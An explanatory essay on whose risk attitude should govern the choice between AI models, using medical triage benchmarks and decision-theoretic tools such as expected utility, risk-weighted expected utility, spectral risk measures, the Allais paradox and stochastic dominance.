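# Whose Risk Attitude Should Govern the Choice Between AI Models

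## What is being chosen and who is affected

An organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) model can test it beforehand but cannot know how it will do on the next case. In choosing a model, the organisation is in effect choosing an outcome distribution, which is a set of possible results, each with its probability. One model may do better on average, while another does slightly worse but fails less badly. Which is better depends on how much weight bad results get against good ones, a weighting that decision theorists call a risk attitude. The organisation, the people who use the model and the people its mistakes may hurt can reasonably have different risk attitudes, so somebody has to decide whose will count. Decision theory, ethics and social choice theory all bear on that question.

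Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, offers a real example of this choice. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six language models sort 300 patient messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency referral. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the four levels, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.404. But of the 63 messages that called for urgent review or emergency care, GPT-4o-mini rated 62 as at least urgent and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 55. Zhou and Li conclude that a model with a lower overall score may be preferable when the priority is to avoid missing urgent cases. These figures illustrate the choice but are no guide to what a hospital should buy, because the test was small, the confidence intervals on the two overall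 scores overlap, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

More testing would not remove the difficulty. Even if a hospital knew exactly how often and how gravely each model errs, it would still have to decide how much average performance to give up for milder failures, unless one model were better on every count. The stakes can be high. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 24 AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Following a system's recommendations directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

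### The parties to a deployment

For example, a hospital might offer its patients a triage assistant. A man at home describes his chest pain, and the model recommends that he stay there, book an appointment or come to the emergency department. The company that trained the model and decided to release it is the developer. The hospital, which chose the model and put it into use, is the deployer. The man is the user. Third parties neither deploy nor use the assistant but are affected by it, such as a woman in the waiting room who waits longer whenever the assistant sends in someone who didn't need to come.

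*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviews 27 studies and projects that, for every 10,000 emergency visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are modelled using assumed thresholds, and no hospital has observed them. Still, the benefit would go to the few patients whose illness staff would otherwise have missed, while everyone in the queue would bear some of the burden of the extra false alarms.

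Who fills each role depends on the deployment. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, describes a department where nurses working with an AI tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately. There the nurse is the user, and the patient is a third party. Having a professional involved does not reliably protect the patient from the model's errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a deployment in which harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters and clinicians adopted them, fully or partly, in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed.

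European law makes some of the same distinctions. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "provider" as one who develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and a "deployer" as one who uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The man with the chest pain is neither, but the Commission's *Recital 13* page notes that use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes emergency triage. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition doesn't specify how much extra a bad outcome should count, so two hospitals could agree about the risk in the Act's sense and still pick different models.

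### What a risk attitude is

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) isolates the idea with a case in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally. With Treatment 1, she loses 2 years for certain. With Treatment 2, she has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none.

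The average loss under Treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, slightly less than the certain loss of 2 years under Treatment 1. A risk-neutral patient, who ranks options by average value alone, takes Treatment 2. A risk-averse patient may take Treatment 1, accepting an average loss that is 0.2 years larger to rule out losing 18 years. Thoma claims that both choices seem rationally permissible, although the two patients agree on the value and probability of every outcome. They differ in their risk attitude, which is how much weight they give the worse possible outcomes relative to the better ones once those values and probabilities are fixed.

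Not everyone accepts that both patients are rational. On the orthodox theory, a rational person maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. If utility measures how much she values those outcomes, she must choose Treatment 2. Lara Buchak is the best-known dissenter. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she treats the attitude to risk as a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Buchak (2016) describes this attitude as a balance between prudence, which guarantees that things will not turn out too badly, and venturesomeness, which leaves room for something great. She holds that it is up to the individual where to strike that balance.

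People differ in how much risk they accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that in the lottery experiments of the economists Holt and Laury, 56 to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29% risk-neutral and 6 to 15% risk-seeking, depending on the condition. Those lotteries paid in money, so some of the caution may arise because a second hundred dollars is worth less to most people than the first. Thoma avoids that problem in her case by stipulating that every year counts the same.

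A hospital choosing a triage model faces the same problem as a patient, but across thousands of cases. If the model's errors are independent, the hospital's yearly results will be close to the model's average, whereas a patient has only one case, and its result may be far from that average. A model that is fairly safe for the hospital can therefore still be risky for each patient it advises.

### What a risk attitude is not

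A hospital that prefers the model with fewer missed emergencies may simply think that a missed emergency is very bad, which is a judgment about outcomes. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how to study that judgment separately. The researchers asked models how likely the patient in a written case was to need emergency care, and separately asked for a recommendation. From the two answers, they worked out how much worse each model in effect treated a missed emergency than a needless referral. A triage service that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds about one in eleven. The threshold rises to about ten in eleven if the service considers a needless referral ten times as bad. Yamin and colleagues hold that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a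 crowded urban department and a remote clinic may reasonably weigh the two errors differently.

All of that is compatible with risk neutrality. A hospital can set the ratio at ten and then simply minimise average loss. It is risk-averse only if it would then accept a higher average loss to make the worst results less bad. Much of GPT-4o-mini's appeal in Zhou and Li's test probably comes from how a hospital weights the two errors, not from risk aversion. Their overall score does not count a missed emergency as worse than a needless visit, but a risk-neutral hospital might well do so.

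Theorists dispute the line between a person's attitude to risk and how much she values each outcome. An expected utility theorist can account for the cautious patient's choice by supposing that the eighteenth year lost matters more to her than the first, which treats her caution as part of her utilities. In *What is risk aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) note the complaint that this conflates two attitudes, but they also resist treating risk attitudes as wholly distinct from what a person desires. Keeping the two separate helps when comparing models, because a hospital can then state how bad each kind of error is before it says how much weight the worst cases should get.

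Risk attitudes are also distinct from beliefs about probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and agree that the chance of getting a table there is about 50%. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one, which takes reservations. Since they share their beliefs and values, only their risk attitudes can explain the difference.

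Hospitals seldom agree this closely on how well a model will perform on average. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o was the most accurate of five models on clinical cases as originally worded, at 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for physicians. When they rewrote patients' descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial tone, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that was the least accurate on the original wording, never lost more than 3.62 points under any rewording. A hospital that expects calm, clearly written messages will therefore estimate a different average for GPT-4o than one that expects emotional or colloquial ones. The two hospitals disagree about a fact, which a few months of patient messages could settle, but no such record would show that Kate was wrong to book.

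Sometimes nobody knows the odds. In a thought experiment due to Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds black and white balls in equal number and another holds them in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on black or on white. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) points out that no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, since black and white cannot both be less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one. Theorists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. It may be why a hospital passes over a new model with excellent scores for an older one with a long record. Zhou and Li saw no severe under-triage from their four leading language models, but their test contained only 26 emergencies, so the true rate remains quite uncertain. Disliking that uncertainty is different from giving extra weight to a known 1% chance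 of disaster.

Finally, a model that acts on someone's behalf makes risky choices of its own. If Kate's AI assistant chooses the fashionable restaurant without asking her, Clatterbuck and colleagues would say that the assistant has a risk attitude that does not match hers. For a deployer, this tendency helps shape the distribution of outcomes, whatever the deployer's own risk attitude. If a hospital wants mild failures, choosing the model that holds back most could easily backfire in cases like those Wu and colleagues studied. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in that study, and doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

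### Choosing on someone else's behalf

If more than one risk attitude is reasonable, a person choosing for herself can follow her own, but the hospital is choosing for other people. Thoma distinguishes three answers to what someone choosing for another person should do, assuming the two already agree about the values and probabilities.

On the permissive view, the decision-maker may apply any reasonable risk attitude, including her own. Thoma cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, because the decision-maker is accountable for what happens. The case for using the deployer's risk attitude to choose between AI models fits most naturally under this view. The view permits the hospital to use its own attitude, which is a weaker claim than saying that the hospital's attitude is the right one.

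On the required view, one attitude is correct for choices on behalf of others, whatever the decision-maker or anyone else prefers. Risk neutrality is the oldest candidate. Buchak instead argues that a decision-maker who doesn't know the other person's attitude should apply the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, because nobody could fault the decision-maker for being too careful within reasonable bounds. Thoma observes that Buchak's original argument does not explain why excessive caution should be easier to excuse than excessive daring.

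On the deferential view, the decision-maker should follow the risk attitude of the person she is choosing for, or her best estimate of it. Buchak accepts this when the attitude is known. Some defenders argue that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest; others appeal to respect for her autonomy. Intuition is unlikely to decide between the three views, since Buchak and Bovens report opposite intuitions about the same kind of case. There is also little sign that people follow a settled norm in practice. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found little relation between what people predict others would choose and what they then choose for them.

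Deferring to users' risk attitudes can also lead to a different choice of model than deferring to those of third parties. This problem doesn't arise in Thoma's central example, which has a single patient, but the triage assistant affects both groups. The man with the chest pain may be cautious by temperament and want a model that almost eliminates the worst mistakes, even if it causes many wasted trips. The woman in the waiting room waits longer because of some of those trips, and she might be more willing to take risks than he is even if they valued every outcome alike.

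Thoma suggests that the duty to defer to a person's risk attitude may be stronger when the decision-maker makes a choice that the person would ordinarily have made herself than when a policy-maker makes one that was never hers. This seems to favour deferring to the user, who could have ignored the assistant and telephoned a doctor. The woman in the waiting room had no such decision to delegate. That could be a reason to give her risk attitude less weight or, since she never agreed to the gamble, more weight.

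## Expected utility, risk-weighted expected utility and spectral risk measures

Once a hospital has decided how bad each kind of error is, it still needs a rule that turns a model's outcome distribution into a single score. Decision theorists and financial mathematicians have developed such rules largely separately, yet two of their best-known rules share a formula. Three invented triage models illustrate how the rules work and where they differ.

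Suppose the hospital rates the result of each case from 0, a complete failure, to 100. Equal steps on the scale matter equally, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 70 to 80, which makes the rating a utility. Model A gives 70 in every case. Model B gives 80 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. Model C gives 72 with probability 0.98 and 0 otherwise.

### Expected utility

Expected utility (EU), the probability-weighted average, has the formula

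EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here n is the number of possible results, uᵢ is the utility of result i, and pᵢ is its probability. Model A scores 70. Model B scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73, and Model C scores 0.98 × 72 + 0.02 × 0 = 70.56. A hospital that maximises expected utility therefore ranks them B, C, A.

The spread of the results affects this score only through the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two coin flips. On the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. On the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. If these are amounts of utility, both flips have an expected utility of 4.5, and an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them. Defenders of EU as the only rational rule accept this, but most other people would care which coin they flipped.

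### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's alternative is easiest to follow if the same average is first added up in a different way. Start with the worst result, which the chooser gets at the very least, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Model B guarantees 10 and offers a 0.9 chance of 70 more, so its expected utility is 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73, as before. Buchak's rule passes each of those chances through a risk function r before multiplying. With the results ordered from worst to best, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

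REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where Pᵢ is the probability of a result at least as good as result i. The function r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so impossible improvements count for nothing and certain ones count in full.

If r(p) = p, REU is just expected utility. Buchak explains the other cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A risk-averse chooser has a convex r, one that gets steeper as p rises, and so gives proportionally less weight to a benefit the smaller the share of cases in which it arrives. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses r(p) = p² as his example of a convex function. With that r, the three models score as follows:

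- A: 70
- B: 10 + 0.9² × 70 = 10 + 0.81 × 70 = 66.7
- C: 0 + 0.98² × 72 = 0.9604 × 72 = 69.15

The ranking is now A, C, B, the exact reverse of the ranking by expected utility.

REU with r(p) = p² is the average result of the worse of two independent cases, because if one case has probability p of reaching a given standard, both have probability p² of reaching it. For Model B, both cases go well 81% of the time and at least one goes badly the other 19%, which gives 0.81 × 80 + 0.19 × 10 = 66.7. With r(p) = p³, the hospital would score each model by the average result of the worst of three independent cases.

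The ranking changes well before the exponent reaches 2. As the exponent rises from 1, A overtakes C at about 1.39 and B at about 1.46, and C overtakes B at about 1.48.

Comparing the weight on the better half of cases with the weight on the worse half is one way to judge how cautious a given r is. Under r(p) = p², the better half gets r(0.5) = 0.25 and the worse half gets the remaining 0.75, three times as much. Buchak thinks some ratios are too high to be reasonable. Mogensen reports her suggestion that giving the worse half five times as much weight is not unreasonable but is close to the limit.

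### Spectral risk measures

Financial mathematicians started instead from the properties that a numerical measure of a portfolio's risk should have. The best-known list of these properties defines a "coherent" risk measure. If one portfolio does at least as well as another in every event, it must not count as riskier. The risk of two portfolios combined must be at most the sum of their separate risks. Doubling every holding must double the risk, and adding a sure amount of cash must lower it by that amount.

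Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, whose journal version is *Spectral measures of risk* (2002), described a large class of measures with these properties. Acerbi reports risk as a loss, with a minus sign in front. With the sign flipped so that higher is better, a spectral risk measure is

M = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q(p) dp

In the formula, a model's possible results are arranged from worst to best along a line of length 1, and each takes up a length equal to its probability. The quantile function q(p) is the result at position p. For Model B, q(p) is 10 along the first tenth of the line and 80 after that. The "risk spectrum" φ(p) is the weight the chooser gives to position p, and the integral adds up the weighted results.

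Acerbi proves that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if φ is never negative, never rises as p goes from worst to best, and has a total of 1 over the line. He summarizes this by saying that a measure is coherent "if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". He treats any φ that meets these conditions as a legitimate attitude to risk, so he has no counterpart to Buchak's outer bound on what is reasonable.

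The most familiar spectral measure is expected shortfall, the average result in the worst share α of cases. Its weight is 1/α along the first α of the line and zero beyond it. At α = 10%, Model A scores 70. Model B scores 10, because its bad results fill the whole worst tenth. For Model C, the worst tenth is made up of the 2% of cases that score 0 and another 8% that score 72, so the average is (0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 72) / 0.10 = 57.6. At α = 1%, A and B still score 70 and 10, but C scores 0.

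Model C also shows why expected shortfall can't always be computed by averaging every result at or below the 10th percentile. C's 10th percentile is 72, which is also its highest result, so this method averages the entire distribution and returns 70.56. The method fails whenever many cases share the same result, as they often do on a four-level triage scale. Acerbi warns that the resulting measure isn't coherent in general, and he reserves the name conditional value at risk (CVaR) for it. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* (Acerbi and Simonetti, 2002) points out that other writers use CVaR as a synonym for expected shortfall, so a hospital that reads "CVaR" in a vendor's report should check which calculation the vendor did.

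Value at risk, a cruder statistic, is the result at one chosen position on the line. At the 5% position, A has 70, B has 10 and C has 72, so C looks safest. C's disasters happen in only 2% of cases, so they fall before the 5% position and don't affect the figure. Value at risk breaks Acerbi's second condition because it puts all the weight on one position and none on the worse positions before it. He describes someone who relies on it as an investor who looks at the threshold of her worst losses and neglects the losses themselves.

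Expected shortfall ignores changes in the results at the good end of the line. If an update raised Model B's good results from 80 to 95, its expected shortfall at 10% would still be 10. Acerbi therefore suggests that anyone who wants to distinguish such options should choose a φ above zero along the whole line.

### Why the two formulas are the same

With utility as the scale of results, REU with a convex risk function is a spectral risk measure. To see why, collect the terms in Buchak's formula that contain a given utility uᵢ. It appears once with a plus sign, multiplied by r(Pᵢ), and once with a minus sign, multiplied by r(Pᵢ₊₁). So

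REU = the sum over i of uᵢ × [r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁)]

where P₁ = 1 and Pₙ₊₁ = 0. Result i takes up the stretch of the line from 1 − Pᵢ to 1 − Pᵢ₊₁. If every position p on the line carries the weight r′(1 − p), where r′ is the slope of r, then the total weight on that stretch is exactly r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁). Therefore

REU = ∫₀¹ r′(1 − p) q(p) dp

which is Acerbi's formula with φ(p) = r′(1 − p).

Acerbi's three conditions then match properties of r. The weight φ is never negative because r never decreases. The total weight is r(1) − r(0) = 1. φ never rises from worst to best exactly when r is convex, because convexity means that the slope of r never falls. A risk-seeking chooser, whose r is concave, has an REU score but no spectral risk measure.

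For r(p) = p², the slope is 2p, so φ(p) = 2(1 − p). The weight is 2 at the worst position, 1 at the median and 0 at the best. For expected shortfall at 10%, the matching risk function is zero until p reaches 0.9, then rises linearly to 1. An improvement that reaches only 90% of cases gets no weight, so B's good results don't affect its expected shortfall. An improvement that reaches 98% gets a weight of 0.8, and 0.8 × 72 gives the 57.6 found above.

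The translation also works in reverse. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that every convex, continuous weighting of probabilities yields a spectral measure. The only convex functions r this excludes are those that jump at p = 1, which puts extra weight on the single worst result. Acerbi and Simonetti extend the definition to allow this extra weight. If all the weight is on the worst result, the measure equals the worst case.

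The shared formula is Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" of choice under risk, which leaves the scale of results unchanged and expresses caution only through the weighting of probabilities. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) presents the dual theory as a special case of rank-dependent utility, the family to which REU belongs. These works use different conventions. The 2021 paper applies its weighting function h to the probability of doing no better than a given result, whereas Buchak applies r to the probability of doing at least as well, so h(p) = 1 − r(1 − p), and a cautious chooser's h is concave. Van Beesten (2024), in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, works with losses, so the worst cases have the highest values.

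To apply the formula to test results, a hospital sorts its N test cases from worst to best, multiplies each result by a weight that never increases along the list, and adds the products. Acerbi shows that this version of the formula is coherent for any N and approaches the true value as N grows. For r(p) = p² and ten cases, the weights are 0.19 for the worst case, 0.17 for the next, and down to 0.01 for the best. If Model B fails once in the ten, it scores 0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 80 = 66.7, as before.

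### How risk-averse choosers can disagree

| Measure | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 70 | 73 | 70.56 | B, C, A |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 70 | 66.7 | 69.15 | A, C, B |
| Expected shortfall at 10% | 70 | 10 | 57.6 | A, C, B |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | 70 | 10 | 0 | A, B, C |

All three risk-averse measures rank A first, but they disagree about B and C. At the 10% level, C is far ahead of B because most of the results in C's worst tenth are good. At the 1% level, B is ahead because it scores 10 and C scores 0. If A were unavailable, the hospital could not choose between B and C just by deciding to be risk-averse. It would also have to decide whether it is more worried about fairly common bad results or rare terrible ones.

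Moderate risk measures can produce this kind of conflict too, not just extreme ones such as an average over the worst 1% of cases. If a chooser gives 90% of the weight to expected utility and 10% to the worst case, Model B scores 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 10 = 66.7, the same as under r(p) = p², and C scores 0.9 × 70.56 = 63.5. This chooser ranks B above C, while the chooser who squares probabilities ranks them the other way round. Both are well inside Buchak's suggested limit.

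It isn't clear which of these two is more cautious. Van Beesten proposes a scale based on the fact that every spectral measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls at different levels. An expected shortfall's degree of risk aversion is the share of cases it leaves out, so the degree is 0.9 at the 10% level and 0.99 at the 1% level. For a mixture, the degree depends on how one averages the degrees of its components, which van Beesten leaves open as a parameter. A plain average gives 1/3 for r(p) = p² and only 0.1 for the chooser who puts 10% on the worst case. Another setting, which depends only on the weight on the very worst position, reverses the order, giving 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second.

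All these scores treat a single case as the gamble. A hospital could instead apply the same r to its average result over a year. With 10,000 independent cases, Model B's yearly average would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around a mean of 73. Under r(p) = p², B would score about 72.9, against 70.5 for C and 70 for A, and would rank first again. So a hospital has to decide whether it is being cautious about single cases or yearly averages before its choice of r can settle the ranking. The yearly calculation also depends on the cases being independent, because a fault that hit every case in the same week would not average out.

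### Caution from a curved utility function

An expected utility maximiser can also be risk-averse in a sense. Suppose the figures from 0 to 100 measure how good each result is, and the hospital maximises the average of some function of those figures rather than the figures themselves. If the function is concave, so that each extra point adds less than the one before, the hospital will turn down some gambles that have a higher average than the alternative. With the square root as the function, Model A averages 8.367, B 8.366 and C 8.316. Converted back to the original scale, these are as good as a guaranteed 70, 69.99 and 69.15, so A ranks just above B, and B ranks above C.

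As Thoma points out in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a chooser who includes her caution in her utilities in this way can keep the axioms of expected utility theory, which many people find compelling, but her utility function no longer measures only how much she values each result.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak uses two coffee drinkers to illustrate the complaint that expected utility theory conflates two attitudes. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but won't risk ending up with none. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, and expected utility theory has to describe them with the same kind of utility curve. Similarly, one hospital might have no particular dislike of risk but think that advice scoring above, say, 70 is no better than advice scoring 70. Counting every result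 above 70 as 70 gives A 70, C 68.6 and B 64. Another hospital might value every point equally but dislike risk, and using r(p) = p² for it ranks the models in the same order.

Curved utility also has difficulty representing moderate caution. Buchak cites the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The first refusal implies that the value of an extra dollar falls so fast as she gets richer that even unlimited winnings have only limited value. A risk function avoids this problem. A chooser who values every dollar equally and has r(0.5) = 0.47 also turns down the small bet, since −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.3, but she accepts the larger one if the prize exceeds about $1,128.

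Finance researchers have tried to convert a utility function directly into a risk spectrum, with poor results. Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, examined an attempt by Dowd and colleagues, who gave the spectrum an algebraic form similar to the utility function's. For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, the measured risk fell from 1 towards 1/2 as the parameter meant to express risk aversion rose from 0 to 1. Dowd and colleagues counted such odd results against spectral measures, but Wächter and Mazzoni blame the conversion and base spectral measures on the dual theory instead.

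### The Allais choices

A defender of curved utility could reply that, for any ranking of A, B and C that a risk function produces, some utility curve produces the same ranking. But the French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that no curve can reproduce. Mogensen presents them using a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and prizes of up to $5 million. The same choices can be applied to AI models by replacing the tickets with 100 equally likely cases.

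| Model | 89 of the cases | 10 of the cases | 1 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| G | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the hospital first chooses between D and E for its ordinary messages, then between F and G for very obscure ones, where either model is useless 89 times out of 100. When people are offered the same choices with money, most prefer the equivalent of D to E, because D is certain to do well. They also prefer the equivalent of G to F, because both will probably fail and G offers more if it succeeds.

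No utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(70) and u(100) for whatever values the chooser likes. If she prefers D to E, then

u(70) > 0.89u(70) + 0.10u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(70) from both sides leaves

0.11u(70) > 0.10u(100) + 0.01u(0)

If she prefers G to F, then

0.10u(100) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(70) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(100) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(70)

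This contradicts the earlier inequality, whatever the shape of u. Within each pair, the two models give identical results in 89 cases, which cancel out for an expected utility maximiser. The remaining choice is the same in both pairs, between eleven cases at 70 and ten cases at 100 plus one at 0.

REU with r(p) = p² and the table's utilities unchanged does fit. D scores 70, and E scores 0.99² × 70 + 0.10² × 30 = 68.9. F scores 0.11² × 70 = 0.85, and G scores 0.10² × 100 = 1. Moving from D to E or from F to G lowers reliability by one percentage point. The drop from 100% to 99% reduces the weight by 0.0199, while the drop from 11% to 10% reduces it by 0.0021, about a tenth as much.

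The common choices may not be reasonable. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made them himself when Allais put the question to him, but later decided he had been wrong. Other defenders of the theory say the table leaves out a difference between the failures. A patient who gets a 0 from Model E would have had good advice from D, and the hospital will have to explain that to her family, whereas a patient who gets a 0 from G would very probably have got a 0 from F too. If the first failure is worse than the second, the two zeros should have different utilities, and the common choices no longer contradict the theory.

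That reply is persuasive where the extra regret or blame is real, since a hospital ought to count it among the outcomes. But as Buchak notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a theorist can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, expected utility theory may rule nothing out. Stefánsson and Bradley take a more disciplined approach, which lets people value chances themselves as well as final results. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites work that also raises doubts about REU, questioning whether it can accommodate the Allais choices.

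### When the risk attitude cannot matter

A hospital can sometimes avoid the dispute over whose risk attitude should govern, because one model is better under every attitude in a broad class. Stochastic dominance tests for this, and Wächter and Mazzoni give its two standard versions. Let F(x) be the probability that a model's result is x or worse.

Model X first-order dominates Model Y if F for X is never higher than F for Y and is lower for at least one x. X is then at least as likely as Y to exceed any standard the hospital sets. Every expected utility maximiser who prefers higher results therefore prefers X, whether she is cautious or daring. Under REU, no risk function ranks Y above X.

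Second-order dominance is a weaker relation, so it holds more often. X second-order dominates Y if the area under F from the bottom of the scale up to x is never larger for X than for Y, and is smaller for at least one x. Every expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function then ranks X at least as high as Y. Equivalently, X's expected shortfall is at least as high as Y's at every level from just above 0 to 100%. Every spectral measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls, so every spectral measure also ranks X at least as high as Y. The test for when all cautious choosers must agree is therefore the same whether caution is modelled with a concave utility function or a risk function.

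None of A, B and C dominates another in either sense. A has the best worst case, so neither B nor C can dominate it, but it also has the lowest average, so it can't dominate them. B has a higher average and a better worst case than C, so C can't dominate B. B doesn't dominate C either, because C's expected shortfall is higher at every level between about 2.3% and 69.5%, and a chooser who concentrates on that range will prefer C.

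Small changes would settle some of these comparisons. If an update raised Model A from a guaranteed 70 to a guaranteed 71, it would second-order dominate C, whose average is 70.56, and no risk-averse chooser would have a reason to pick C. A risk-seeking chooser still might, since C scores 71.3 with r(p) = √p, for example. If A scored a guaranteed 72, it would match C's good results and avoid its disasters, so even a risk-seeking chooser would have to prefer A. A would have to reach a guaranteed 73 to dominate B for every risk-averse chooser.

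## How often these measures rank AI models differently

The figures for models A, B and C were chosen to make the measures disagree. If real models ranked the same by average and worst-case results, a hospital could choose the top one without deciding whose risk attitude counts. In the few published tests that allow a comparison, the two rankings are mostly the same, and most of the models that change places have similar averages. One 2026 test of business tasks found much larger reversals.

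### Average harm and the worst 5%

The most direct comparison is in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which tested 11 models on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without knowing which model had written it. *SHARP* combines the four ratings by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results and taking the negative logarithm of the product. A harmless answer scores 0, and the score climbs steeply as any rating approaches 1. Each model's scores are then averaged over all the prompts and over its worst 5%. The second average is the model's expected shortfall. Because the scores measure harm, lower is better for both averages.

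| Model | Mean harm | Mean harm in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
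| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Only one of the 55 possible pairs of models changes order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly less harm than Gemini 1.5 Pro on average but more in its worst 5%.

Even that reversal may be noise. To estimate the uncertainty, Abhishek and colleagues redrew the 901 prompts at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats. The two models' 95% intervals overlap for both the mean (0.387 to 0.516 for Claude, 0.402 to 0.524 for Gemini) and the worst 5% (3.301 to 4.247 for Claude, 3.152 to 3.831 for Gemini). Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, so the proper test is to calculate the difference between them on each redrawn set of prompts. By that test, 44 of the 55 pairs differ in the tail, but the paper gives individual results for only six pairs, which don't include Claude and Gemini.

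Abhishek and colleagues also state that models with similar average harm can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no such pair appears in the table. Their example of a "decision flip" is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

The logarithmic scale may hide some disagreement, because taking logarithms before averaging already gives near-maximal failures extra weight, much as a curved utility function would. Averaging the combined harm on its original scale from 0 to 1 instead puts Mistral Large ahead of DeepSeek-Chat, so a second pair differs in order from the tail ranking. Within each of the four kinds of harm, two or three pairs change places, all of them with close averages. The cut-off for the tail hardly matters, since moving it from the worst 5% to the worst 10% or 2.5% swaps only one pair each time.

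A more serious limitation is that the test measures only harm. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect refusal or deflection. A model that declined every prompt would do very well on both measures, but a hospital could not use it for triage.

### An earlier result based on win rates

An older study, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), seems to show a bigger effect. It combined eight automatic metrics into one score for each answer. It ranked models by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats its rivals, and by relaxed versions of first- and second-order stochastic dominance. Flan-T5, an early Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the dominance rankings. Nitsure and colleagues caution against win rates because these don't measure how badly a model fails.

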